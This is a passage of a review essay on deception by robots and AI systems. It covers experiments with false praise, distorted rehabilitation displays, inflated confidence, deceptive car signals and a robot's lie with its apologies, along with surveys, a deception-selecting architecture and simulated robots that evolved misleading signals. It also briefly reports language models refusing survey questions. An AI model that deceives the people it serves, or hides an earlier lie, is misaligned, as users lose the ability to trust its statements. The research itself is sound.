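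Cao and colleagues' own planner also adjusts after every trip. After every second trip, it also changes the starting point for later adjustments, to allow for how the observer is learning. It kept the observer's probability for the real goal lowest throughout, with slightly longer routes. But after each trip it received the observer's exact probabilities for every goal, which a real convoy would hardly ever get from its enemies. In a further test, simulated pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought likeliest. They caught this planner least often, though more often as the observer gained experience.

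## What happens to people whom robots deceive for their benefit?

Deceiving a patient for her own good works only if she ends up better off, and a lie that helps her at first may stop helping once she discovers it. Researchers have tested several kinds of helpful deception on people, but most of the experiments ended before anyone found out.

### False praise for older adults

In 2016, Shim and Arkin tested whether false praise could help older adults with a task modelled on rehabilitation exercises. They recruited 34 people aged 58 to 95, with an average age of 69. Each person sorted pills into weekly organisers while answering ten memory questions. For each question, a recording read out a string of letters such as "L K H C Q T R" and stopped without warning, and the person had to name the third letter from the end. In one session a Nao robot responded to each answer with a happy or sad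 gesture, and in another a screen turned green or red.

Half of the participants received honest feedback throughout. The others received honest feedback on their first two wrong answers, but after that the robot or screen treated wrong answers as correct. The switch to deception depended only on the number of errors. The robot didn't consult a casebase, estimate anyone's frustration or compare the likely effects of honesty and deception, so the study didn't test the selector that Shim and Arkin had described a year earlier.

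With the robot, the deceived group answered 5.33 questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for the group that wasn't deceived. Shim and Arkin report a p-value of 0.5, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. So false praise didn't improve performance on the memory questions. Shim and Arkin give no results for the pill sorting.

The figures are inconsistent, however. With the printed variances of 0.97 and 1.95, the difference would be significant and favour honesty. A p-value of 0.5 would require nearly everyone to have got all ten questions right or all ten wrong. The deceived group's averages also can't come from 17 people, half of 34, though they could come from 15. Perhaps the analysis left out two people who made too few errors to be deceived. That would have lowered the deceived group's average unfairly, since the honest group could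 still include people who made few errors.

The deception was also slight. The robot gave each person false praise 1.93 times on average, and never more than three times. But the praise may still have hidden something that mattered to them. Shim and Arkin had told participants that they would earn $15, $10 or $5 depending on their performance, and the false praise began at the third wrong answer, which put them in the $5 group. Everyone received the full amount, but if pay had really depended on performance, the robot would have been hiding their drop to the lowest pay.

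### Less effort or more engagement?

The evidence for a benefit comes from a workload questionnaire that participants filled in after each session. The deceived group gave lower average ratings on all six questions. Three of the differences were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold: frustration (p = 0.044), time pressure (p = 0.009) and effort (p = 0.006).

If the six questions were independent and deception had no effect, at least one would still show a significant difference at the 0.05 threshold about a quarter of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by six, to about 0.0083, and leaves only the difference in effort significant. Holm's method, which is less strict, would also keep the difference in time pressure. The difference in frustration is not significant under either correction, although Shim and Arkin conclude that the robot's deception significantly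 reduced frustration.

They suggest that the deceived participants reported less effort because they were more engaged in the task. But participants were asked how hard they had worked to reach their level of performance. People who believe they are doing well may try less hard, which would explain the deceived group's lower scores at least as well. Measuring attention, or how long people chose to continue, could help distinguish these explanations.

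Participants rated the robot as more helpful and trustworthy than the screen, and one described "a sense of wanting to please the robot". These reactions might make a robot's praise more persuasive than a green light. But the ratings pool responses from people who received honest feedback and people who didn't, so they don't show how deception affected trust.

### A screen that understates a patient's strength

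Rehabilitation researchers have better evidence that false feedback can change what people do. Bambi Brewer and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the device that understates patients' force. A person moves or presses with a finger against a robot while watching a display of her performance. If the display shows only two-thirds of her force, she must press 50% harder to reach the same mark.

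The researchers wanted to keep this distortion too small to notice. *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004) reports that older adults without impairments could detect a difference in force only when it reached about 31 percent, and that the threshold for one person with a motor impairment was 46 percent. Distortion based on these thresholds increased the older adults' force by 72.5 percent and the impaired person's by 97.7 percent.

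The display also affected how hard the exercise felt. Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005) found in *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* that the feedback accounted for 99 percent of the variation in a subject's effort ratings, even when it was false. This suggests another explanation for the 2016 result. The robot's praise may have made the memory task seem easier without changing how hard anyone worked.

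In *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2006), the changes in people's movement persisted when the display disappeared, and even when the researchers had told them in advance that it might be distorted. So this benefit doesn't depend on perfect trust in the display, although a general warning isn't the same as discovering that a therapist has been misleading you for weeks.

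There is much less evidence of a medical benefit. *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment* (Brewer, 2006) describes initial tests with three people who had long-term impairments from a stroke or brain injury. All three performed better than their assessment at the start of each session predicted, and all showed functional improvements after the programme. One patient didn't notice distortion of up to 92 percent when it increased gradually, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *feedback distortion for rehabilitation* project page. But three patients are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the deception and how much from the exercise. A larger trial would need to give some patients the same exercises with an undistorted display.

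Exaggerating a person's mistakes worked less well. In *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*, Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky trained 51 able-bodied people to move a thumb, or a thumb and index finger, in a particular pattern. In some trials, the display magnified one finger's error by 20 percent. This could redirect improvement from one finger to the other but didn't speed up learning overall.

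### Advice that sounds too sure

A program can also deceive people by overstating its confidence in good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: identifying a painting's period, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment, and a person's income level. Participants answered each question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was really an average of earlier participants' answers.

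The researchers used data from earlier participants to model how people respond to advice. They then searched for the confidence levels that would lead to the most accurate final answers. The resulting formula left the recommended answer unchanged but usually made it look more certain.

They recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the inflated confidence levels. The inflated levels improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. With new participants in Britain, they raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement across both countries was significant (p = 0.009).

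But Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people benefited less from a program's advice when it overstated its confidence. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from a program that was right 70 percent of the time. The program showed one group an average confidence of 70 percent and another group 80 percent. Its advice improved accuracy by 11.9 points in the first group and by only 7.2 points in the second. People in the second group followed wrong advice more often, and only 26 percent of them recognised that the program was overconfident.

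The quality of the advice probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a person answers 65 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the program's. If the program is right 90 percent of the time, it will be right in 83 percent of the cases where they disagree, so she should usually change her answer. If it is right 70 percent of the time, it will be right in only 56 percent of those cases. Pushing her to agree then gains little, and could easily do harm if she had good reasons for the answers she felt sure about. In the first experiment, the advice was right about 90 percent of the time for paintings, where inflation helped the British participants most.

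Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and don't recommend it for practical use. They never told participants whether individual answers were right, so nobody could learn that the program's stated certainty was too high. They also didn't study how people adapt to such a program over time.

### Cheats, referees and ice cream

In games, the intended benefit is often enjoyment. In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly, announced the wrong winner, or changed its gesture after seeing the other player's. People showed more social engagement with the cheating robot. In 2011, Marynel Vázquez and colleagues tested a deceptive robot referee in a multiplayer game. According to Shim and Arkin, the referee increased engagement and enjoyment.

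Esposito and colleagues note that players may see a robot's deceptive actions as deliberate but its verbal deception as unintentional. A robot that changes its hand from paper to scissors is obviously cheating, whereas one that announces the wrong winner may seem to have made a mistake. A robot referee that quietly helped the losing player might therefore make a game more enjoyable without seeming dishonest, but the players' enjoyment could depend on not finding out.

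In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) tested an obvious trick, copied from street vendors who repeatedly offer a customer an ice cream and pull it away. Their robot arm held a toy cone on a rod and dodged the participant's hand with five different tricks before offering the cone again. They recruited 91 people and reported results for 90. Each person received the cone once with the tricks and once without them, in random order.

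People found the deceptive version much more enjoyable and engaging, and rated the robot as slightly more competent. They also found it less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe with it. Safety ratings didn't differ significantly between people who managed to take the cone and those who didn't. Doubling or halving the length of the routine didn't significantly change the ratings either.

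So a person can enjoy a deception and still trust the deceiver less. The enjoyment may be worth the lost trust for a robot that sells ice cream, but it would not be for one that later has to lead the same people out of a burning building.

### What a warning does

Researchers can study how people react to discovering a deception by telling them about it and observing their behaviour. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the program was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them how often it had been right during practice. The proportion who recognised overconfidence rose from 26 to 74 percent.

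The extra information reduced people's trust in the program's advice as well as in its confidence figures. They rated the overconfident program's general ability at 4.2 on average, compared with 5.2 among people who hadn't received the information. They followed less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice, so their final results didn't improve significantly. They had good reason to ignore the confidence figures, but the program was still right 70 percent of the time.

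Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, tested a warning in a situation where misplaced trust could cause a crash. A self-driving car is going straight through a junction while a human driver wants to turn left across its path. The car can display a green arrow to signal that it will yield or a red arrow to signal that it will go first.

In one of Liu and colleagues' deceptions, the car shows the green arrow when it intends to go first. A driver who has already decided to wait will think the car is slowing down, so she brakes harder to stay behind it, which leaves more time between the two vehicles. This works only if the car correctly predicts that she will wait. If she believes the arrow and turns, the deception creates the danger it was meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues calculated that successful deception was possible in 40 of 484 real encounters.

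They then tested 24 drivers in virtual reality, warning half of them in advance that the display might be false. Among the unwarned drivers, the average time between the vehicles was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 seconds with one that was always accurate, and 3.40 seconds with one that was sometimes deceptive. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a display rather than from the deception.

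Liu and colleagues point out that six of the twelve unwarned drivers had a longer gap with the deceptive strategy (3.59 seconds) than with honest signals (2.92 seconds). Given the overall averages, the gap for the other six must have fallen from about 3.6 seconds with honest signals to 3.2 with the deceptive strategy. The strategy was meant to help in only some encounters, so a fair test would identify those encounters before the drive and check whether the drivers in them did better.

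After driving with the deceptive display, unwarned drivers rated their trust in it at 8.1 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for warned drivers. Ratings after the honest display were similar, at 8.3 and 5.2, so the warning affected trust much more than the deception did. Warned drivers and the car took longer to clear the junction with either display than with none. But warned drivers weren't less safe, and with the honest display they left significantly longer gaps than unwarned drivers did, perhaps because they relied less on the arrow.

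These experiments show how expecting deception changes people's behaviour, but not what happens when someone relies on a robot, benefits from its lie and learns the truth afterwards.

### Apologising for a helpful lie

Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard came closer to this in *Lying about Lying*, a 2023 driving experiment with 341 people online and 20 in person. Participants had to rush a dying friend to hospital in a simulated car. Its robot assistant said it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they learned there had been no police and asked the robot why it had given them false information.

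The robot gave one of five responses:

- it apologised for deceiving them;
- it gave a more emotional apology for deceiving them;
- it apologised and explained that it had lied to keep them from driving recklessly;
- it said only that it was sorry;
- it didn't apologise or admit anything.

People were about three and a half times as likely to avoid speeding when the robot gave its false warning as when there was no robot. It's less clear that the lie helped them, since the instructions said the friend would die if they took too long.

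None of the responses fully restored trust. The simple "I'm sorry" worked best, and of the three responses that admitted the deception, the explanation worked best. The simple apology may have worked because it didn't tell people that the robot had lied, so they could assume that its sensors had failed. A designer who chose that apology to regain trust would be deceiving people again to hide the first deception.

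In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied a robot that broke its word during a game and then tried to make amends. According to the summary of their findings in *When Robots Say No* (2025), an apology can help when people blame the loss of trust on incompetence. A robot that has lied can benefit from apologising in this way only if people mistake the lie for incompetence.

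Most newer trials study robots that make mistakes. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust before a task, after the robot succeeded, after a planned failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection. The apology only partly restored trust. People felt better about how the robot communicated, but their belief in its reliability and abilities recovered less. A lie could instead leave people confident in a robot's abilities but suspicious of what it tells them.

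A promise to do better can also backfire. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people lost more trust in a robot that made such a promise and failed again than in one that didn't respond to its failure. If the same is true of lies, a robot that may still deceive people when that seems useful shouldn't promise to be honest.

None of these experiments directly measures whether a helpful lie still benefits people after they discover it. The driving experiment, for instance, would need a second journey to test this. Drivers who knew about the lie might ignore a true warning about ice, and the danger could outweigh any safety they gained from driving slowly the first time.

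### Effects over weeks and months

The experiments differ in how long they followed people. In the table, a dash means that the researchers reported no measurement of that kind.

| Deception | While people believed it | Once they knew or expected it | Over several weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False praise for memory answers | No better performance; less reported effort | – | – |
| Understated force or movement | More force and movement | Movement still changed after a warning | Better hand function in a few patients, with no comparison group |
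| Inflated confidence in advice | More accurate answers in one experiment, less improvement in another | Less trust and more rejection of good advice | – |
| False signals from a car | Slightly longer gaps between vehicles | Less trust and slower crossings | – |
| Teasing with a cone | The trick was obvious | More enjoyment, less trust and perceived safety | – |
| False police warning | Less speeding | Trust recovered only partly | – |

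Only the rehabilitation work followed people for weeks, and it measured movement in a few patients rather than their trust in the therapist or the machine. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 studies of robot deception and found effects ranging from lower trust to better engagement and performance. That range is hard to interpret because most of the studies in the table lasted a single session. Kim and colleagues suggest that repeating their ice cream routine could make it less novel or damage trust more.

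*What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (Rogers, 2024), a dissertation on robots that lie to benefit others, examines how people interact with deceptive agents over time. It also covers how people's expectations and the agent's design and presence affect their responses.

In a longer version of the 2016 study, researchers could tell some of the deceived participants about the false praise and invite everyone back a week later. Participants who had been told would know that after their second mistake, the robot would make a happy gesture whatever they answered, so they couldn't learn from its praise whether an answer was right. They might still find the praise encouraging, as people sometimes do with a friend who praises everything, and then the robot would no longer need to deceive them.

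## When do people accept deception by a robot, and can a selector follow their judgement?

Most people might condemn a robot's lie even when the lie helps someone. So a designer who wants a robot's selector to respect public opinion needs to know which deceptions people accept, and why.

Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, describe three online surveys of American adults from early 2023. The human survey asked about a person who might deceive a learner, and produced 86 usable responses. The text survey replaced that person with a robot (82 responses), and the video survey added footage of the robot (78 responses). All three covered the same situations:

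- An instructor can give false encouragement to a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills.
- A swimming teacher can promise to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, without intending to.
- A player can lose a game of Connect 4 on purpose, or let the other player cheat, to keep a child or a 70-year-old interested.

The researchers treated pill sorting and swimming as high-risk and the game as low-risk. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted deception.

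| Situation | Human survey | Text survey (robot) | Video survey (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24 | 14 | 23 |
| Swimming lesson, child | 29 | 18 | 33 |
| Board game, older adult | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Board game, child | 71 | 51 | 51 |

Melo Cruz and colleagues had registered five predictions in advance:

- *Most people will oppose deception in the high-risk situations.* They did, in all three surveys.
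- *Most will accept occasional deception in the game.* This was only partly right. A significant majority accepted it from a person, but from a robot only when it played an older adult in the text survey.
- *If both learners in the high-risk situations are frustrated, people will be more willing to deceive the older adult than the child.* The surveys found no significant difference.
- *If both are calm and doing well, people will be more willing to deceive the child.* They were, in all three surveys. In the text survey, 29 percent accepted deception only for the child and 6 percent only for the older adult.
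- *Age won't matter in the game.* Most comparisons showed no significant difference, which the researchers count as agreement. But with about 80 people per survey, they could easily have missed a modest one.

The researchers warn that their situations differ in more than risk. The word "game", which appears only in the low-risk descriptions, might have influenced people. The child in the swimming lesson also discovers the lie at once, while the older adult might hear many false compliments and never find out. Still, people's written explanations suggest that danger mattered. In the text survey, 61 percent of those who ruled out all deception in pill sorting mentioned that it could have fatal consequences.

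Some of the results are also less certain than the statistics suggest. Each person answered three questions about each game and roughly seven about pill sorting, but the tests of the first two predictions treat every answer as if it came from a different person. This hardly matters when 86 percent of answers oppose deception. But if the 82 people are counted as 82 observations instead of 246, the 60 percent who accepted a robot's deception of an older player is no longer clearly different from an even split.

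### Do people judge a robot as they would a person?

Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by another human, but their figures don't fit this very well. Acceptance was 2 to 21 percentage points lower in the text survey than in the human survey for all four situations. They also report that 37 percent of people rejected deception in the games in the human survey, 37 percent in the text survey and 62 percent in the video survey, but their tables give 33, 45 and 49 percent.

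The swimming lesson is a reason to read such differences cautiously. The researchers didn't want to film a child in danger, so people in both surveys read the same description of the lesson. Yet 33 percent of answers in the video survey accepted the deception, compared with 18 percent in the text survey. Videos of the other situations may have affected people's answers, or the two groups may have had different views. Only the 21-point drop for the game with a child is clearly larger than this 15-point gap.

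### What the robot hides

In another study, people's approval depended on what the deception was about. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested three kinds of deception distinguished by the philosopher John Danaher. Each of 498 people read one of three stories:

- *External state deception* misrepresents the outside world. A care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon. He died three years ago.
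- *Hidden state deception* conceals something the robot can do or is doing. A cleaning robot in a holiday rental records video without the guest's knowledge.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests a feeling or ability that the robot lacks. A robot carrying a couch says it will be sore tomorrow, and its worried co-worker tells it to stop.

On a scale from −100 to 100, average approval was 23 for the lie to Maria, −39 for the complaint about soreness and −75 for the secret recording. People rated the lie and the complaint as about equally deceptive, at 62 and 60 out of 100, so their approval didn't depend only on how deceptive an act seemed. Many justified the lie by saying it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings.

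Of 161 people asked about the secret recording, 111 said that the property's owner or manager was also being deceptive. Shim and Arkin's taxonomy does not include the human behind the robot.

Each kind of deception was represented by only one story, so it's hard to know what people were objecting to. The recording invades a guest's privacy and serves someone else, while the lie is meant to comfort the person who hears it. A robot that hid a camera to detect Maria's falls might have got a very different rating. People were also judging written stories, and AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) quotes Rosero as saying that in-person or simulated encounters would probably reveal more about how people perceive such behaviour.

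### Two camps

Averages can also hide disagreement. In their 2016 study of false praise, Shim and Arkin asked the older participants to rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this helps humans averaged 3.24, the statement that it should always be honest averaged 3.0, and the statement that it can deceive people in an appropriate situation averaged 3.38. The last average is low for a statement that already assumes the situation is appropriate.

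Shim and Arkin interpret these averages as indecision, but the variances they report, between 0.88 and 1.18, are close to the variance of 1 that a group split evenly between "disagree" and "agree" would have. If everyone had been undecided, the variance would have been 0. Acceptance rose slightly when the statement included a particular context and the condition that the deception was strictly for people's benefit.

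Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, found a clearer split. They asked 147 people to imagine two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One could mislead the other in three ways:

- by falsely reporting that an area was clear, to steer the teammate elsewhere;
- by inventing a blocked door, because the true explanation for a roundabout route was too long;
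- by blocking the teammate's path, so that the teammate would have to unlock a door that the deceiver also needed.

One group of participants imagined deceiving a human teammate, another judged a robot that deceived a human, and a third imagined deceiving a robot. In all three groups, opinion was split between people who accepted misleading a teammate for the greater good and people who rejected it. Overall, when a human was deceived, it made little difference to people whether the deceiver was a human or a robot. They were more lenient when the robot was deceived, and about 60 percent approved of telling it the lie about the door.

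Approval of that lie largely disappeared when people learned that a human teammate would find out. This suggests that some of them had approved of a lie without consequences, which a designer can't promise. In ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), Kambhampati described participants as open to deception for the greater good, especially with a robotic teammate, which is true of many of them but leaves out the other camp.

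### A selector that copies survey answers

The pill-sorting selector by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, part of an ethical architecture from Georgia Tech and Penn State, is meant to turn opinions like these into a robot's decisions. They built its casebase from 100 ordinary adults' answers and 22 from ethics experts, all collected in early 2020. The ordinary adults gave their own ethical choices, but according to *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), the experts applied formal ethical frameworks, so their answers don't necessarily show what they would do themselves.

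The robot makes its choice as follows:

1. Someone chooses a set of cases in advance. One set represents ordinary adults, and the others represent utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics.
2. The robot finds the case in that set that best matches the person's performance and mood.
3. It picks deception or truth at random, using the probabilities stored in that case.
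4. It picks a suitable gesture, also at random, so that its behaviour doesn't become repetitive.

It makes sense for a robot to vary its gestures, but varying whether it deceives is harder to defend. Suppose 70 percent of people would deceive in some situation. A robot that deceives 70 percent of the time in that situation will disagree with a randomly chosen person 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A robot that follows the majority and always deceives there will disagree only 30 percent of the time.

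The random draw is worse where most people object to the deception. In the text survey, 14 percent of answers accepted deception by a robot in pill sorting, and 86 percent opposed it. A robot that deceived with a probability of 14 percent after each mistake would tell the truth about most mistakes, but over ten mistakes it would have a 78 percent chance of deceiving the person at least once.

The effects of the two features also depend on the task. In the text survey, 39 percent of people accepted deceiving a calm child who was doing well at swimming, but 15 percent accepted it if the child was frustrated. For the older adult sorting pills, acceptance rose from 16 percent for a calm person to 23 percent for a frustrated one. A robot that applied its pill-sorting cases to a swimming lesson would wrongly predict that frustration makes deception more acceptable.

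The robot's choices match the survey answers on average because it was designed that way, but this doesn't show that people who met the robot would approve of what it did. In 2022, Chen, Arkin and colleagues were planning tests with people. Arkin's publication list, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, runs to April 2026 and includes no report of such a test.

### Asking a language model

A robot could instead describe the situation to a language model and follow its advice. Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, put the questions from the text survey to six models in October 2023 and compared their yes-or-no answers with the majority answers from the 82 people. They asked each model about each situation only once, so they couldn't tell whether it would give the same answers again.

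OpenAI's GPT-4 came closest to the human majority, giving a different answer on only two questions. Both were about whether a robot should deliberately play badly after a child had made a poor move. GPT-4 recommended it, while 54 percent of people opposed it if the child was calm and 52 percent if the child was frustrated. Most of the other models that answered were stricter than people about the games and recommended against letting the human player win. Anthropic's Claude refused to answer the questions about swimming, and Cohere's Coral refused to answer any.

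In the high-risk situations, the majority opposed deception on every question. The models that answered agreed with the majority on all but one, where GPT-3.5 accepted deceiving a calm child. This agreement is weak evidence that the models can follow people's judgement, because a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the majority every time.

Counting agreement with the majority also treats close and lopsided questions alike. If 52 percent of people oppose an action, a model that recommends it counts as disagreeing with the public, even though nearly half of people share its view. A better test would collect many answers from each model and compare how strongly the model and the public lean on each question. All six models are now old, so their results are weak evidence of the advice a robot would get from a current one.

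Rogers and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. Many people thought that losing to an older adult on purpose was fine because she would enjoy herself and it was only a game. None of the models gave these reasons. GPT-3.5 and Claude objected, as did some people in the surveys, that losing on purpose would be unfair and might insult her abilities.

### What philosophers disagree about

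Even a selector that predicted public opinion perfectly might choose wrongly. In *Why robots need to deceive (and how)* (2017), Isaac and Bridewell defend some robot deception on the grounds that norms can conflict. Rosero and colleagues explain the view this way: honesty is a *standing norm*, which directs an agent's typical behaviour, but a *superseding norm* can override it. For example, someone who insincerely praises a depressed friend's new haircut may be putting the friend's mental health before honesty. On this view, a social robot that could never make such a choice would be socially incompetent.

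However, people can find a superseding norm for almost anything. When Rosero and colleagues asked how people would justify the secret recording, 23 mentioned robberies or safety, though this purpose was not stated in the story. If a robot deceived whenever it could name a more important goal, its decisions to deceive would depend heavily on whoever ranked its goals.

According to Melo Cruz and colleagues, Sharkey and Sharkey take the opposite position, that deception by a robot is never acceptable, and worry about its effects on society as well as on the person deceived. One of their concerns is that people who overestimate a robot will let it make decisions it isn't qualified to make.

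Maria's story is the obvious objection to an absolute ban on deception. If the robot tells her the truth every time she asks, she may learn of her husband's death again and again. It could say that he isn't home at the moment, which is true, but this would mislead her just as a lie would. A defender of the ban could answer that Maria's case is unusual, and that manufacturers would use any exception made for her to excuse much less kind deceptions.

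Danaher's position lies between these two. He considers hidden state deception especially serious because people who discover a concealed ability may feel betrayed. He is less concerned about superficial states such as displays of emotion, as long as the robot shows them consistently and its design doesn't create false expectations. Participants in Rosero and colleagues' study agreed with him about the hidden camera, but they also disapproved of the robot that complained of soreness.

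Some evidence about displays of emotion comes from outside written stories. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* describes a field study in which older adults used a robot designed to be only slightly deceptive about its emotions. In interviews, 21 percent called it deceptive, and all of those who did had medium or high scores for attachment to it. But asking people whether a robot deceived them is a poor way to detect successful deception, because anyone it fooled completely will say no.

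Danaher's categories can also overlap in a single act. Suppose the robot that finds the woman with the crushed leg smiles at her. The smile falsely suggests that her leg is fine, conceals the robot's estimate of the danger, and displays a cheerfulness the robot doesn't feel. The categories help identify what might be wrong with the smile, but they don't determine whether the robot should smile.

Matthias's *Robot lies in health care* (2015) sets conditions for one domain rather than a general rule, and bases them on how deception affects a patient's trust and autonomy. This makes the question more manageable, but the conditions can still conflict. Learning to sort her own pills makes a patient more independent, and false encouragement may keep her practising. But if it also leaves her believing that she can sort them safely when she can't, it undermines that independence.

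### Approval and consent

Three of the architecture's designers, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner, question in *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* whether a robot should follow the majority. They give the example of speeding, which may be common among drivers without being ethical. Experts aren't an easy alternative, since they disagree with one another, and the project identified them only as philosophy professors who teach ethics. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that an action is more likely to be right if both ordinary people and experts support it. Where there is no consensus, they would let a robot do what at least some people consider reasonable, mainly when little is at stake.

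Another weakness of majority approval is that the people who approve are usually not the people who would be deceived. Respondents to the 2023 surveys were about 40 years old on average, and they were deciding what a robot could tell a 70-year-old. Their approval is useful evidence of what will cause public outrage, but it doesn't give the robot permission to deceive a particular person who would object.

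Consent in advance would come from the person who bears the risk. A rehabilitation patient could agree that her display may sometimes understate her strength, and Brewer's experiments suggest that such a display can still work after a warning. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* points to a related test for negotiations, which is whether one party has invited the other's trust. A care robot invites trust almost all the time, unlike a poker player making a bet. If the robot asked for consent to deceive, the patient would know that she can't always take its word.

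Asking for consent can itself reduce trust, however. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite a study in which trust fell when a robot merely suggested that it could lie. A robot also can't get consent in some of the cases where deception is most tempting. The woman under the rubble has never met the robot, and Maria can no longer give informed consent, though she could have left instructions before her illness advanced. A general agreement signed months earlier shouldn't be enough to justify deceiving a patient who now asks directly for the truth.

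So consent is a better basis for deception than majority approval, but it covers fewer cases. A selector could use both as limits instead of turning survey answers into probabilities. It would tell the truth by default, and consider deception only if the person had agreed to that kind of deception and most people also found it acceptable. If the person asked directly for the truth, it would tell them regardless. Shim and Arkin might consider this rule too strict, since the robot would have to tell the woman under the rubble the truth about her leg if she asked.

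Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

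## Do agents that learn deceive when the models say they should?

Most of the agents described so far deceive because their designers gave them a rule or a planner for it. An agent can also learn to deceive while pursuing some other goal, without any built-in test of whether deception is worthwhile. Such agents provide a way to check Wagner and Arkin's test, under which an agent should deceive when it depends on its partner and the two are in conflict. If the test is right, agents should learn to deceive under those conditions and to be honest when they and their partners share interests.

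### Robots that evolved false signals

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved simulated robots that searched for food in an arena three metres square (*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, 2007). The food and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could light a blue ring around its body that the others could see. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison. A blue light near the food could help others find it, but only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

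A neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot, and an artificial genome set the strength of each connection. The genomes were random at first, so the blue light had no meaning. The program ran for 500 generations of 100 colonies each, breeding each new generation from the successful robots in the last, with some mutation.

The researchers varied the robots' relatedness and the level of selection. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The program bred either from the best individuals or from all the robots in the best colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

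In three of the combinations, robots that could use the blue light collected more points than robots whose lights the researchers had disabled. Among clones selected by colony, the light came to mark the food in 12 runs and the poison in the other 8. But when the robots in a colony were unrelated and the program selected individuals, they tended to light up far from the food, even though they still tended to approach blue light in 17 of the 20 runs. These colonies did worse than colonies with disabled lights.

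It seems odd that the robots kept approaching a misleading light. Floreano and colleagues suggest this explanation:

1. Early on, the robots lit up at random. They gathered around the food, so there was more blue light there than elsewhere.
2. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food more often, and selection favoured them.
3. Once the others approached blue light, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by lighting up somewhere else.

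They tested part of this by forcing robots to light up at random, and those robots did evolve to approach the light. The attraction also weakened over the last 200 generations of the main experiment, as it should if the signal was becoming less reliable.

The results fit the conflict test only if the matrix records which genomes survive rather than how many points each robot scores. Every robot gained points in the same way and lost them when others crowded it out, so a matrix of points would give the same result for all four combinations. But a clone that misled its colony would harm copies of its own genome, and a robot selected by colony needed its colony to do well. Only unrelated robots selected as individuals could gain by making the rest of their colony do worse.

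Robots can also evolve to hide information. In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots competing for food quickly evolved to conceal its location, but they never completely stopped revealing it. As their lights became less informative, robots had less to gain from concealment, so selection for concealment weakened. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) reports that about 60 percent of the robots never lit up near the food and about 10 percent mostly did. A designer who looked only at the equilibrium of a game with opposed interests might have expected the lights to carry no information.

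### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

An evolved robot has no stored plan that anyone could inspect for an intention to mislead. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, offer a definition for learning agents that relies only on what the agents do and would do. A signaller deceives a target about a statement if:

- the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
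- the target believes the statement, and it is false;
- the signaller doesn't believe the statement.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. It intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway.

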